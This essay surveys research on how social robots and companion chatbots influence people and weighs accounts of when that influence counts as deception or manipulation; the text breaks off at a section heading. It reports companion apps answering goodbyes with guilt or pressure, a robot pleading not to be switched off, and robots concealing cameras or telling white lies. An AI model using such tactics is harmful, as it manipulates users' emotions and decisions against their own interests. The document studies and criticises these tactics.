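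The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, they also considered that participants may have realised they were in no danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the study. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Most of the volunteers were also students, who may trust technology more than other people do. Following an emergency guide to an unfamiliar exit can also be reasonable, since the guide may know which exit is closer.

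People were much less forgiving in computer simulations. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) report that in their earlier experiments a robot could lose much of its users' trust after a single mistake. They then used a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants to test ways of regaining that trust. An apology, a promise to do better or an additional reason to trust the robot could each work, if the robot offered it when it asked people to trust it again. None of these methods requires the robot to have become more reliable, so a maker could use them just as well for a robot that doesn't deserve trust.

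*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports results from another simulated emergency. One robot offered to lead some participants all the way to an exit, while robots standing at set points directed others onwards. Some participants also saw a crowd running in the opposite direction. The percentages show how many participants followed the robot's guidance.

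| What participants had seen | Robot led them to the exit | Robots directed them from point to point |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake by the robot, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd | under 12% | 3% |

Other people's behaviour mattered more here than the robot's record. The participants in the smoke-filled hallway had no crowd to watch, which may be one reason they all obeyed the robot.

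Wagner, who worked on both experiments, says that attempts to confirm simulation results with physical robots have had mixed success. In 2021 he knew of only one other team that had tested a physical robot on people in an evacuation experiment, and about 12% of evacuees followed it. The figure of 26 out of 26 is therefore a poor guide to how often people obey robots in general. It does show that people who are hurried and have nobody else to ask may follow a robot even when it is visibly incompetent.

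Wagner still recommends that evacuation robots act with authority, because people often hesitate to leave a building and a commanding robot could save them. Such a robot could just as effectively send people the wrong way, and Wagner says that nobody should deploy one without first showing that it will do no harm.

### Group pressure

The psychologist Solomon Asch devised the standard test of group pressure in 1951. A participant sits with several people who are secretly working for the experimenter, and each says aloud which of three lines is as long as a target line. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all give the same wrong answer. Asch's participants went along with them in about a third of those rounds, although the right answer was easy to see.

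Vollmer and colleagues replaced the experimenter's helpers with three Nao robots, which are humanoids 58 centimetres tall. Each had its own voice and eye colour, and sometimes looked at the participant after answering. The researchers randomly assigned 60 adults to do the task alone, with three people or with three robots, with 20 adults in each group. The adults' accuracy fell significantly when the other people gave wrong answers, but wrong answers from the robots had no detectable effect on accuracy.

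The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a primary school, 21 of them alone and 22 with the three robots. The children with the robots were less accurate when the robots were wrong, and 74% of their errors in those rounds matched the robots' answers. They did no worse when the robots were right, so it is unlikely that the robots had simply distracted them.

Vollmer and colleagues could not easily recruit children to pose as participants, so nobody knows whether the robots exerted more or less pressure than classmates would have. The children may also have been deferring to the adult who brought the robots in. Vollmer and colleagues reply that this is still pressure exerted through a robot, and that most robots will belong to some person or organisation. This is a good answer for commercial robots, because a child who thinks that adults are behind what a toy says is usually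 right, and those adults may work in marketing.

The finding that adults resist is less certain. With 20 people in each group, the experiment had a reasonable chance of detecting a medium or large effect but could easily have missed a small one. Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018) note in *Humans Conform to Robots* that two other teams had found no conformity among adults in similar tests with robots. They suspect that the task was the reason, because when anyone can see which line is longer, a robot that answers wrongly just looks defective.

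They therefore had 30 adults play a game with no obvious right answer. In each round, players received a word, such as "irony", and chose which of six whimsical drawings represented it best. Three robots, snowman-shaped toys 15 centimetres tall, played too. Half the participants saw how many players had picked each card before making their final choice, and half did not. In six of the 20 rounds, all three robots chose the same card, which was reasonable but different from the player's initial choice. Participants who could see this switched to the robots' card 29% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could not. Many stopped switching after the robots had chosen incorrectly.

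Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people take advice because they are unsure, from normative conformity, in which they deny the evidence of their own eyes. The players had good reason to treat three matching answers as information. Salomons and colleagues still showed that a robot need not look human to sway adults. Most of the advice that people might want from a companion robot (what to eat, what to buy, whether to call the doctor) concerns questions that are uncertain, like the drawings, rather than ones they can settle by looking, like the lines.

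Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adults still can't resist*, used Asch's line task again but put one robot in a group of people instead of surrounding the participant with robots. They argue that people will usually meet robots this way, and they found that the robot induced normative conformity in adults. This does not contradict the earlier result, because here other people in the group agreed with the robot.

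They also made the robot disagree with a group that was wrong. When the robot gave the correct answer, participants conformed less and were more accurate, though a human dissenter had a somewhat stronger effect. When it gave a different wrong answer, participants conformed less but were no more accurate. A robot that is right can thus help someone resist pressure from other people.

### Encouragement

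A robot may also simply urge a person on. *The Robot Made Me Do It* (Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a gambling game that psychologists use to measure risk-taking. Each key press pumps up a balloon on a screen and earns the player a penny. The player can bank the money at any time, but loses it if the balloon bursts first. The chance of bursting is 1 in 128 on the first pump, 1 in 127 on the second, and so on.

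The researchers divided 180 psychology students, 154 of them women, equally between three conditions. The first group played a balloon-pumping game alone, with 30 balloons. The second played beside Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.21 metres tall, which gave the instructions and then kept quiet. In the third group, Pepper also made encouraging remarks, such as "Why did you stop pumping?", whenever a player stopped before 50 pumps or burst a balloon.

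The median player in the encouraged group pumped 23% more often than the median player who was alone, and 22% more often than the median player beside the quiet robot. The encouraged students also burst more balloons. After a burst, students who played alone pumped about a fifth less on the next balloon, while the encouraged students did not cut back. The quiet robot had almost no effect on how much risk people took, which counts against the idea that a robot's mere presence puts pressure on people.

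The encouraged students also earned about 20% more than those who played alone, which the game's odds explain. Every bursting point from 1 to 128 is equally likely, so a player who plans to stop after *n* pumps keeps the money with probability (128 − *n*)/128. The expected winnings are *n*(128 − *n*)/128 pence, which is highest at 64 pumps, so a robot that objects when people stop before 50 is giving sound advice. The experiment shows that a robot's urging can change behaviour, but not that it can persuade people to take a bad bet.

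The study by Hanoch and colleagues also does not show how much of the effect came from the robot. No group received the same remarks from a person, a loudspeaker or a message on the screen, and Hanoch and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a digital assistant would have had a similar influence. They raise the possibility of using robots in anti-smoking campaigns, but they tested only whether encouragement increases risk-taking, and only with small sums of money.

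### Emotional appeal

Horstmann and colleagues studied how people respond when a robot appears to have something to lose. They told 85 participants, nearly all students, they were helping to test a new algorithm. Each spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and was polite and businesslike with others. A hidden experimenter chose its replies from a script. At the end, a voice over a loudspeaker told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked.

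For 43 of the participants, chosen at random, the robot then protested, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said that it was scared. Thirteen of them left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Those who did switch it off waited ten seconds on average if it had protested, and just under five if it had not.

Of the 43 people whose robot pleaded to stay on, 30 switched it off and 13 left it on. Some of the 13 said they did so out of compassion or because the robot did not want to be switched off. Others were curious whether it would keep talking, were afraid of doing something wrong, or pointed out that they had been given a choice, so pity does not explain every case. Any company that earns money while its robot is on would still be interested in a plea that keeps nearly a third of users from switching it off.

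The robot's friendly style of conversation made no significant difference to whether people switched it off. Among people who heard the protest and still switched the robot off, those who had met the businesslike version hesitated longest, for about 14 seconds. Horstmann and colleagues think this was because an emotional outburst did not fit the impression these people had formed of the robot. Designers therefore cannot assume that an otherwise machine-like robot will not affect people emotionally. The protest also delayed people who thought well of robots, but it had no clear effect on how long people with a very negative view of robots hesitated.

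Orders from an authority can easily outweigh such sympathy. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment by Bartneck and others in which an experimenter ordered people to give a robot electric shocks. All of them went up to the maximum voltage, although they showed compassion for the robot and felt uncomfortable. The students with the Nao, by contrast, received an invitation they could ignore rather than an order.

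A robot's expression alone may be enough to influence children. In *Emotionally Expressive Robots*, Zibetti, Palmer and colleagues (2025) asked 22 children aged 6 to 11 from a Paris school to design a necklace with QTRobot, a 63-centimetre-tall humanoid with a face on a screen. When a child held up a coloured bead, the robot showed happiness or sadness with its face, its body or both, without speaking. The child could then keep the bead or choose another.

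Each child did this 12 times. In 241 of the 264 trials, the children kept the bead after a happy reaction or replaced it after a sad one. The sad reactions are better evidence of the robot's influence, since a child who has just picked a bead would presumably keep it anyway. After a sad reaction, the children changed their bead in 124 of 132 cases. A sad face together with a drooping body worked no better than either alone, so removing only the robot's gestures might not weaken its influence.

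Zibetti and colleagues call this a pilot study, and its main weakness is that it didn't include a robot that showed no emotion for comparison. The children also had to cooperate with a robot that could communicate only through its expression, so a child may have read the frown as "not that one" without feeling pity for the robot. The frown changed what the child did either way, but only a child who thinks the robot is really sad would find it hard to leave when the robot looks unhappy about it. Emotional displays can also backfire. Zibetti and colleagues cite an experiment by Becker and others in which people trusted an emotional robot less, and cooperated with it less, than a neutral one.

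### Attachment and the moment of goodbye

Attachment takes longer to form than a laboratory session lasts, so some of the clearest accounts come from products already in use. In 2023 the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot without a body, removed the chatbot's ability to hold erotic conversations. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) recounts that users were so distressed that the company posted information about suicide prevention, and that it later restored the feature for people whose "relationship" had begun before the change. Babel and colleagues mention owners who mourned their robot dogs, so attachment does not depend on conversation.

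Attachment to a robot may also affect what people buy. Berzuk and colleagues cite research in which one-sided relationships of this kind, which people also form with celebrities and fictional characters, increased people's intention to buy and their impulse purchases. They also report that a robot persuaded people to disclose intimate information by first telling them "secrets" of its own. A companion robot that someone keeps at home for months has many opportunities to do the same.

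*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines the moment when a user tries to leave a conversation. It studied apps on a screen, not robots. Users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, depending on the data set, and in more than half of the longest ones. A goodbye therefore signals to the software that a user is about to leave, and the most involved users say goodbye most often.

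The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. A language model simulated a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 1,200 times in all. Five of the apps responded with emotional pressure, in 37% of cases on average. Some replies made the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), some offered something interesting, such as a selfie the companion had just taken, and some described the companion physically holding the user back. The Star's *Harvard researchers just documented how AI emotionally manipulates people* (2025) reports that the sixth, the wellness app Flourish, never did this, so a companion app evidently doesn't need such replies.

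In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies to a goodbye increased people's activity afterward by up to 14 times. The multiple is large partly because people who receive a plain farewell have little reason to type anything more. People stayed because they were curious or angry at the pressure, not because they were enjoying themselves, so a company that measures only minutes of use would count a user who is arguing with the app as satisfied. The same tactics made people more likely to say that they would give up the app and speak badly of it, most of all when the language was coercive or needy.

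The apps applied this pressure to new simulated users, so it doesn't depend on months of attachment. Whether a long relationship makes people more susceptible is a separate question, which is important for a robot living with a lonely person.

When testers said they had to leave, the Miko 3 robot's response closely resembled what De Freitas and colleagues found, but it added a scared face and a swaying body to the words. Their percentages should not be applied to robots, however, because an adult at a keyboard can close a window mid-sentence, while a child has to walk away from something that is looking at her. She may find that harder, or she may forget the robot as soon as she leaves the room.

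### Short sessions, scripts and language models

Berzuk and colleagues warn that researchers often stage experiments on persuasive robots to demonstrate an exaggerated effect, scripting behaviour that no real robot could produce by itself. Hidden operators controlled the robots in the experiments by Robinette, Horstmann, Zibetti and their colleagues. This matters less than it once did, because a robot with a language model can now produce a well-timed plea on its own.

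The novelty of the situation is harder to dismiss. Most participants in such experiments have little experience with robots, and many meet the robot only once. A student who has never switched off a Nao may hesitate because its protest is surprising, and surprise wears off. Salomons and colleagues saw the robots' influence fade within a single game once the robots had made mistakes. Familiarity could also increase a robot's influence, if its owner grows fond of it and comes to rely on its advice. Ten-minute sessions cannot show which of these tendencies is stronger.

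The laboratory results may underestimate how much current robots can influence people, because the robots tested followed scripts. Pepper made its remarks about the balloons in random order, and the Nao made the same plea to everyone. A language model can respond to the reason a person has just given. Even crude tailoring appears to increase a robot's influence. Berzuk and colleagues cite a robot that switched between scripts according to the user's cultural background, which led people to help it for almost 30% longer.

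*Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) describes an early attempt to study persuasion by a Pepper robot that uses a language model. Participants generally liked the interaction, and the robot's voice and gestures seemed to make the greatest impression on them. Some appeared hesitant at first, and trust in the robot and liking for it varied between scenarios. The study offers preliminary insights and a framework for later experiments, but it does not settle whether a language model makes a robot more persuasive than a script does.

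However, they suggest that a more specific character, more context about the decision and more personal information about the user could make the robot more effective. A companion robot that remembers earlier conversations already has much of this, whether or not its maker meant it to persuade anyone.

### Whether a body adds anything

Berzuk and colleagues argue that people respond more strongly to a robot in the room than to a character on a screen. In the research they cite, people gave physical robots more personal space, rated them more warmly and were more willing to comply with their requests. They felt more sympathy for a robot in distress than for a virtual character in the same situation. They even reacted more strongly to a robot beside them than to live video of a robot elsewhere. Size may be part of the reason, since a robot on a monitor looks small and people respond differently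 to tall and short people. Movement probably matters too, since people readily see intentions in moving shapes, even in a moving stick.

Other evidence suggests that having a body makes only a modest difference for some purposes. Wagner reports that his team found little difference in how well people understood directions from virtual, filmed and physical robots, although understanding a direction is not the same as obeying it. Horstmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which a robot's behaviour did more than its physical form to make it seem alive. The companion apps used only words to keep people talking.

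The main experiments show that robots can influence people, but not whether a cheaper device would have influenced them as much. Vollmer, Hanoch, Horstmann and Zibetti and their colleagues all compared a robot with no robot, or with the same robot behaving differently. None of them included a group that met the same character on a tablet. Designers therefore have reason to test the actual product, because a gesture that adds no influence in a bead game might add a good deal when a child is trying to leave.

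A robot's body allows some kinds of influence that a screen does not. Berzuk and colleagues point out that a robot can close its eyes, as if it had stopped watching, while a camera elsewhere on its body keeps recording. They also describe a robot that can hand a person an object but is physically unable to take it back, so a customer in a shop would be left holding the product.

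## When influence counts as deception or manipulation

Manipulation and deception can each occur without the other. The shop robot that leaves a customer holding a product may push her towards buying it, but it has told her nothing false. A robot seal may convince a care-home resident that it is alive, even though nobody wants anything from her. A designer who banned only false statements or only pressure would still allow at least one of these cases.

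### Whether deception needs a deceiver

Sorell and Draper set the strictest condition for deception: a robot's makers must intend people to take it for a real human or animal. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, Sorell and Draper also think deception is wrong only when the deceiver intends to get someone to do something that serves the deceiver's interests.

The case for requiring intention is that calling someone a deceiver accuses them of wrongdoing. Few people would say a neighbour deceived them by giving them the wrong train time in good faith, and it seems fair to ask what a toy maker intended before accusing it of deception. Requiring intention also gives designers a rule they can follow, since they know their intentions long before anyone knows the effects of their product.

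Sharkey and Sharkey focus instead on whoever holds the false belief. The viceroy butterfly is edible but has the markings of a monarch, which birds avoid. It deceives the birds without any intent to deceive. Some people with dementia believe that an ordinary baby doll is a real baby and will give up their own bed so that it can sleep, though the manufacturer only meant to make a toy for children.

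Language models strengthen this argument, because if deception required intention, a manufacturer could avoid the charge by not checking what its product says.

Dropping the requirement has a drawback, because the doll's maker then has a part in a deception too. Sharkey and Sharkey accept this and judge whether a deception is wrong by its likely effects. They fear that if robots seem to care, a child may come to prefer a companion that always agrees with her, and relatives may visit an old man less because his robot seems to keep him company. They also fear that an adult might leave a robot in charge of children because it seems to understand, when it cannot tell a child who picks up scissors for a craft project from one who is about to poke them into a toaster. Developers share the blame for such harms if they should have foreseen them, even if they only meant to entertain.

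Sharkey and Sharkey admit that much of the harm to children is speculative, because an ethics committee is unlikely to approve a study that replaces children's friends with robots. A designer who adopts their test will often have to guess at the harm.

### Imagined relationships and shared performances

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks the deception can be wrong even if it doesn't affect anyone's health or behaviour. He argued in 2002 that a person who imagines a relationship with a robot deceives himself, that this violates a duty to see the world as it is, and that people who design robots to encourage such imagining act unethically. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, quotes a later article in which Sparrow and Sparrow call failing to see the world accurately "a (minor) moral failure" and deny that people are better off for merely believing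 that someone loves them.

This is more plausible than it may sound. Suppose a widow learns that her devoted pen friend was really a marketing department. The discovery would hurt, and she would probably also feel that the letters had been worth less than she thought, even though she enjoyed every one. It is harder to hold a frightened person with dementia to a duty to see the world accurately. Sharkey and Sharkey presume that Sparrow would object to giving such a person a robot seal even if caring for it eased their distress.

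Coeckelbergh doubts that the contrast between reality and illusion describes what happens when people use these machines. He compares their use to stage magic. The software designer Bruce Tognazzini had argued in 1993 that designers, like magicians, may create an illusion as long as they are honest about it outside the show. Coeckelbergh adds that the audience performs too. When a man chats with a companion robot, he, the designer who wrote its code and the company that wants his data are all performing. Coeckelbergh considers these performances equally real, so he would ask what is happening between the performers and whether it is good for the people involved.

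He still thinks a performance becomes a problem if somebody claims that the machine really has emotions, and he notes that some people have more power than others to decide what everyone performs. He wants designs that let users help create the illusion, and he holds them partly responsible for it. That is reasonable for an adult who enjoys robots as a hobby. It is much less fair to people who don't know that it is a performance, a point Sharkey and Sharkey make about the very young and about older people with cognitive limitations.

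### What the false impression is about

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, says that a robot deceives when it gives a signal that breaks the usual expectations for such a signal, and this serves some ulterior end of the robot or of somebody behind it. He then separates deceptions by their subject:

- **External state deception** is about the outside world. A medical robot might mislead a patient about his health to tempt him into unnecessary treatment.
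- **Superficial state deception** suggests a capacity or feeling that the robot lacks.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity that the robot has, such as a camera that keeps recording while its eyes are turned away.

Danaher thinks external state deception raises no special problem, because the rules for people who mislead others about the world should also apply to robots. He also claims, surprisingly, that superficial state deception is usually not deception. Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, so Danaher's partner can only judge whether he loves her by how he behaves. He thinks people should judge robots in the same way. If a robot consistently acts as a friend would, its owner may treat the friendship as real.

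The behaviour has to be complete and consistent. Painted eyes don't show that a robot can see, and a robot that claims to care about its owner but acts against their interests may be a false friend.

The weak point of this argument is that people often know more about a robot than how it behaves. For example, they may know that the toy Purrble's racing heart depends on a simple counter. A dog's whimper is good evidence of pain partly because no company designed it to sound like pain. Danaher could answer that Purrble does too little to suggest real anxiety. This is fair, but the same would be true of most companion robots on sale, so his argument defends few of them. Coggins (2025), in *Friends are not “electric” (characters)*, also rejects the idea that people can be friends with robots, which some philosophers have tried to support with the sociology of everyday life.

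Danaher considers hidden state deception the most serious kind and calls it betrayal. He suggests asking whose motives any robot's signals really serve. The question is based on Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano writes the love letters that Roxane believes come from the handsome Christian.

Public opinion supports Danaher only in part. Tech4Future describes a 2024 survey in which researchers from Brown University and two universities in Virginia gave 498 people three stories about deceptive robots. Participants disapproved most of a cleaning robot that secretly filmed a visitor, an example of hidden state deception. But about half saw no justification for a shop robot that gave a false impression of itself, and 27.7% blamed its designers and developers, compared with 19% for the hidden camera. The survey used only one story for each kind of deception, so the answers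 may reflect the details of the stories as much as Danaher's categories.

### A scale of claims

Babel and colleagues grade robots by what each robot claims about itself. A robot claims humanlikeness through features that resemble a person's, such as a face or speech. It claims agency by presenting itself as acting on its own goals, and selfhood by presenting itself as someone with feelings, desires and a lasting identity. Each claim builds on the one before. The grade does not depend on the qualities people attribute to the robot, so a plain robot vacuum cleaner stays at level 0 even if its owner names it.

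| Level | What the robot claims | Example | When Babel and colleagues would permit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing humanlike | A delivery robot that does not speak | No deception to justify |
| 1 | Humanlikeness, with reminders that it is a machine | An assistant that says it is just a robot before giving its recommendation | Should be standard for most uses |
| 2 | Humanlikeness and agency, without correcting the user | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" | Only for a strong reason, such as better learning or healthier habits |
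| 3 | Humanlikeness, agency and selfhood | A robot that says it will be very upset if a patient skips chemotherapy medication | Only in rare, life-or-death cases, with a stated justification |

They want explicit consent from the user or a guardian at every level. The robot would get it in a conversation, using examples to explain its goals, its methods and the risks.

A single sentence can change a robot's level. If the vacuum cleaner says "I love to vacuum!", it moves from level 0 to level 3, because it speaks, calls itself "I" and claims to love something. If it adds that it is joking and that robots cannot love things, it drops to level 1.

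Designers have a reason to want the higher levels. In an experiment that Babel and colleagues discuss, a Nao robot tried to influence people's estimates of the number of jelly beans in a jar. It influenced them significantly more when it said using its guess would make it happy than when it said its computer vision system had counted the beans.

Consent is hard to rely on at level 3. If a patient has agreed that a robot may pretend to be upset and remembers agreeing, the pretence could become less effective. If she has forgotten, as a person with dementia might, her consent no longer protects her much. Level 2 raises a similar difficulty with children, because somebody has to decide when and how to tell the child that the system is not a person. Babel and colleagues compare this to Santa Claus.

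The scale, which they call a preliminary draft, also does not cover concealment. A robot vacuum cleaner that secretly films a bedroom is not presented as human, so it stays at level 0, although Danaher would call the filming a betrayal.

### Manipulation without a lie

There are at least three competing definitions of manipulation. One is hidden influence, which means steering a person's decision in a way they do not notice or understand. By this definition, a robot manipulates its owner if it sounds disappointed because it has learned that this makes him give in, and he does not know why it sounds that way. The definition explains why people resent learning later that they were manipulated. But some manipulation is visible, such as the guilt-inducing replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues studied.

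Another definition is influence that works through a weakness, whether or not the person notices it. Carli, Najjar and Calvaresi (2022), in *Human-Social Robots Interaction*, come close to this definition when they warn that designers build social robots to draw on human fallibility. Big eyes, a tilted head and a childlike size make people want to protect a robot. Pepper scratches its head or thinks aloud to fill processing time, and people are then more inclined to see its response as carefully considered.

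It is hard to decide what counts as a weakness. The urge to look after small creatures with big eyes, for example, also helps people to be good parents, and a ban on appealing to it would rule out most companion robots. Carli and colleagues propose human dignity as the test, applied case by case to the type of robot, its users and its task. They answer the objection that dignity is too vague by arguing that it has worked in law without a precise definition, for example in the abolition of torture. They leave the procedure for applying the test to future research, so designers cannot yet use it to settle specific choices such as the size of a robot's eyes.

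Manipulation can also be defined as influencing people by whatever works, regardless of whether it gives them reasons they can weigh for themselves. This definition suits machines because it does not require anyone to intend harm or hide anything. A companion robot that keeps using whichever reminder works fits the definition well, unless its designers have restricted it to reminders that give the user a real reason. However, the definition also seems to cover cheerful music in a shop, so it is more useful for identifying designs that need a closer look than for condemning them.

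Suppose the robot whimpers until the man who refuses his tablets takes them. Its influence is open, since he can hear what it is doing, but it exploits his pity and gives him no reason that bears on his health. If the robot instead explains what the tablets are for, it is not manipulating him by any of these definitions, even if the explanation changes his mind.

### A toy that says it is hungry

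A version of the needy toy that Boden and colleagues imagined shows how all these views differ. A plush robot tells a six-year-old girl that it is hungry and keeps complaining until her parents buy it a digital meal for two dollars. None of the authors discusses this exact case, so the verdicts below are inferences from their definitions.

| Account | She believes the toy is hungry | She knows it is a machine and cannot be hungry |
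|---|---|---|
| Sorell and Draper | Not deception, because she does not take it for a real animal | Not deception |
| Sharkey and Sharkey | Deception, and wrong if it is likely to do harm | No deception about hunger |
| Sparrow | Wrong, even if the meals were free | Little to object to if she is only pretending |
| Coeckelbergh | A troubling performance, because she does not know it is one | A game, but the company controls the script |
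| Danaher | Betrayal, if the complaint conceals a sales function | Still betrayal, unless she also knows about the sales function |
| Babel and colleagues | Level 3, with no emergency to justify it | Level 3, unless the toy itself corrects the claim |
| Manipulation as hidden influence | Yes, if she does not know why it complains | Yes, if she still does not know why |
| Manipulation as exploiting a weakness | Yes | Yes, if she still cannot bear the complaining |
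| Manipulation as indifference to reasons | Yes, if the company chose the complaint because it sells meals | Yes, on the same condition |

The price matters a great deal on most of these views, but not on Sparrow's. If the girl could feed the toy with an empty spoon, few people other than Sparrow would object, since children feed their dolls all the time. But she can't decide when this toy is hungry or what it eats, as she could with an ordinary doll. It is hard to call her a partner in the performance when only food her parents have bought counts.

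The toy does not deceive by Sorell and Draper's definition, even though the complaint serves the manufacturer's interests, which is what they think makes deception wrong. They would have to condemn the toy's behavior as manipulation instead.

Danaher would not have to accept that the toy is really hungry, because it doesn't behave enough like a hungry creature. It eats only what the user buys and never gets thinner. He would probably object mainly that the toy's display of need hides an attempt to sell things. Bryson similarly regrets, in *ethics and policy of technology*, that pretending a robot needs to be loved makes it easier to sell.

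The scale of Babel and colleagues gives the least satisfactory result. If the toy said, "I'm only a robot and can't really be hungry, but I'd like my dinner now," the disclaimer might bring it down to level 1, which they recommend for most uses, but the family would still be paying two dollars a meal.

"She knows it is a machine" can also mean several things. A child may know that the toy runs on batteries and still think that it gets hungry. She may understand that it feels nothing without realising that its complaint is a form of advertising. Or she may know all this and want it to stop complaining. Babel and colleagues cite the philosopher Marchegiani, who argues that people who know they are talking to a chatbot can still hold false beliefs about it that lead them to apply social norms where they do not belong. Telling the girl that her toy is a robot therefore corrects only one of the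 beliefs that might make her ask for the two dollars.

### Whether users are in fact deceived

Much of this debate assumes that people believe what robots seem to tell them. The best evidence on people with dementia comes from *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025), a review of 26 studies with 558 participants. The review looked for features that might mislead people, such as simulated breathing or a heartbeat, and for signs that people had formed false beliefs.

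In several studies, people responded to robots as if they could be hungry. One robot, Ryan, had a line saying it was hungry, and a participant said he or she would have liked to take Ryan out to dinner, "but she wasn't hungry". In other studies, people asked whether a robot cat needed feeding, and one woman seemed to enjoy feeding it. When Hiro, a baby-like robot, cried, a participant took it for hunger and said, "I can't breastfeed him." Another, who had severe dementia, tried to undress it, apparently to check its nappy. Some people became distressed because they thought a meowing robot cat was asking for something they could not provide, so an appearance of need can cause harm even when nobody is using it to sell something.

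Not all of these reactions show a false belief. One person said that a robot cat had two broken legs and added, "Good job it's not real!" Another expressed love to a robot seal while pointing out where its batteries were. Beliefs also changed from day to day. In one study, most residents knew that the robot pets were not real animals but often changed their minds when the pets moved.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the studies do not show which features cause deception, and that current definitions make it hard to tell when deception has occurred. They propose a definition based on a distinction in psychology between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, reflective thinking. Anyone may intuitively respond to a purring robot as if it were a cat. The response rests on a false belief if the person does not then correct it by reflection, which dementia can make difficult. Their definition distinguishes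 the person who jokes about the broken legs from the one who looks for a nappy. Applying it requires knowing what someone is thinking, but most of the studies relied on reports by researchers and carers rather than on what people with dementia said about their own experience.

Staff and relatives also shaped what people believed. Only seven studies described how the robot was first introduced. In four of them it was introduced plainly as a robot, and in another, staff treated it like a human baby. Thirteen studies reported how carers or researchers talked about the robot during sessions. In five of these, the carers or researchers kept up the illusion, for example by saying that the robot seal seemed to like someone. None of the 26 studies reported explaining the robot to participants afterwards. A manufacturer can't prevent this by labelling its product honestly, and assessors will miss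 it if they test only the robot.

Healthy older people seem much harder to deceive. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) analysed data from 14 people aged 61 to 90 from two retirement villages. Over four weeks, each had eight short sessions in which a Pepper robot told them about the Seven Wonders of the Ancient and Modern Worlds. For ten participants, Pepper showed emotion in half the sessions. It spoke faster and at a higher pitch with its chin up when "happy", and slower and at a lower pitch with its chin down when "sad". The other four met only a neutral Pepper.

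The emotions made little measurable difference. The ten who saw them rated Pepper as more of a social being than the other four did. However, the researchers compared 13 scales, so one such result could easily be due to chance. The same people's answers after emotional and neutral sessions did not differ significantly on any scale.

Attachment to Pepper was mostly low to medium and did not grow over time. Two people were already highly attached after the first four sessions and remained so. At the end, the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception and asked whether Pepper had been deceptive. Three participants, including the two who were highly attached, said yes. They found the deception acceptable because a robot without emotions would have been too machine-like.

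These results are reassuring about mild emotion in a short history lesson. They are weak evidence about a lonely person who lives with a talkative companion, because 13 of the participants were married or in a relationship and said they were not lonely. Van Maris and colleagues also deliberately kept the deception weak, and they acknowledge that the small sample makes firm conclusions difficult. Asking people whether a robot has deceived them is also unreliable, since anyone it has fully deceived will say no. In *Ethical Implications of Artificial Expression of Emotion by Social Robots*, van Maris (2021) similarly concludes from a wider set of surveys, laboratory experiments and field studies that emotional deception and attachment may have occurred but had little impact on users.

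### The case for white lies

If robots sometimes deceive people without harming them, perhaps they should sometimes do so on purpose. The philosopher Alistair Isaac and the AI researcher Will Bridewell defend this view in *White Lies on Silver Tongues*. According to Danaher, they begin with the unspoken rules of conversation. People usually expect each other to be truthful and relevant, but sometimes politeness matters more. If a friend asks what you think of his poem, you might avoid the question by saying that he must have put a lot of work into it, and both of you can accept that.

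Isaac and Bridewell argue that a speaker deceives by breaking the rules of the conversation to serve an ulterior goal. The words need not be false. A speaker can distract someone with an irrelevant truth, which they call paltering, or flatter an audience without caring whether the flattery is accurate. They conclude that the goal, rather than the truth of the statement, should decide whether a deception is ethical. According to Tech4Future, they also argue that robots must be able to recognise deceptive speech, or malicious people will manipulate them, and to produce it, because people rely on kind deceptions to get along.

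The point about paltering is valuable whatever one thinks of white lies, because a company could check every sentence its robot says for accuracy and still sell a robot that misleads people with carefully chosen truths.

Judging influence by its goal is a problem because somebody has to choose the goal. If a robot lies to a man who refuses his tablets, the goal of protecting his health is a very good one, but the lie takes away a decision that may be his to make. A manufacturer could also persuade itself that whatever keeps customers talking to its robot is good for them.

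Dementia care is the hardest case for a ban on all deception. Wang and colleagues describe a man whose wife became upset every time he said goodbye, so he told her he was going shopping, and she felt sure he would soon be back. Tech4Future reports that in the survey of 498 people, 58% thought a robot was justified in telling a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would soon be home.

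A robot's designer, however, decides in advance for thousands of people she will never meet, whereas the husband knew his wife and could change his story if it stopped comforting her. The survey asked the general public, and Wang and colleagues note that others commonly decide about deception on behalf of people with dementia. In Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin grants that the intention towards such a patient may be good, but leaves open whether even good intentions justify giving a robot the capacity to deceive. One reason for caution is that an owner who knows her robot tells kind lies has less reason to believe it when it tells her that her test results are fine.

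Isaac and Bridewell may also overestimate how much deception kindness requires. The remark about the poem is tactful and probably true. Wang and colleagues report that one proposed ranking of deceptions in dementia care starts with distraction and redirection and leaves outright lies as a last resort. Similarly, when a woman asked her daughter whether a robot seal was a seal, the daughter asked where she thought it had come from, and she guessed somewhere cold. A robot could likewise ask the woman who is waiting for her husband what he is like.

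## Design measures against manipulation

A robot can comfort the waiting woman without lying by asking about her husband, if a designer has prepared it to do so. Most proposed measures against manipulation also involve deciding in advance how the robot will behave, such as what it says about itself or what it does when somebody wants to leave. Each measure prevents only some kinds of influence.

### Telling people what the robot is

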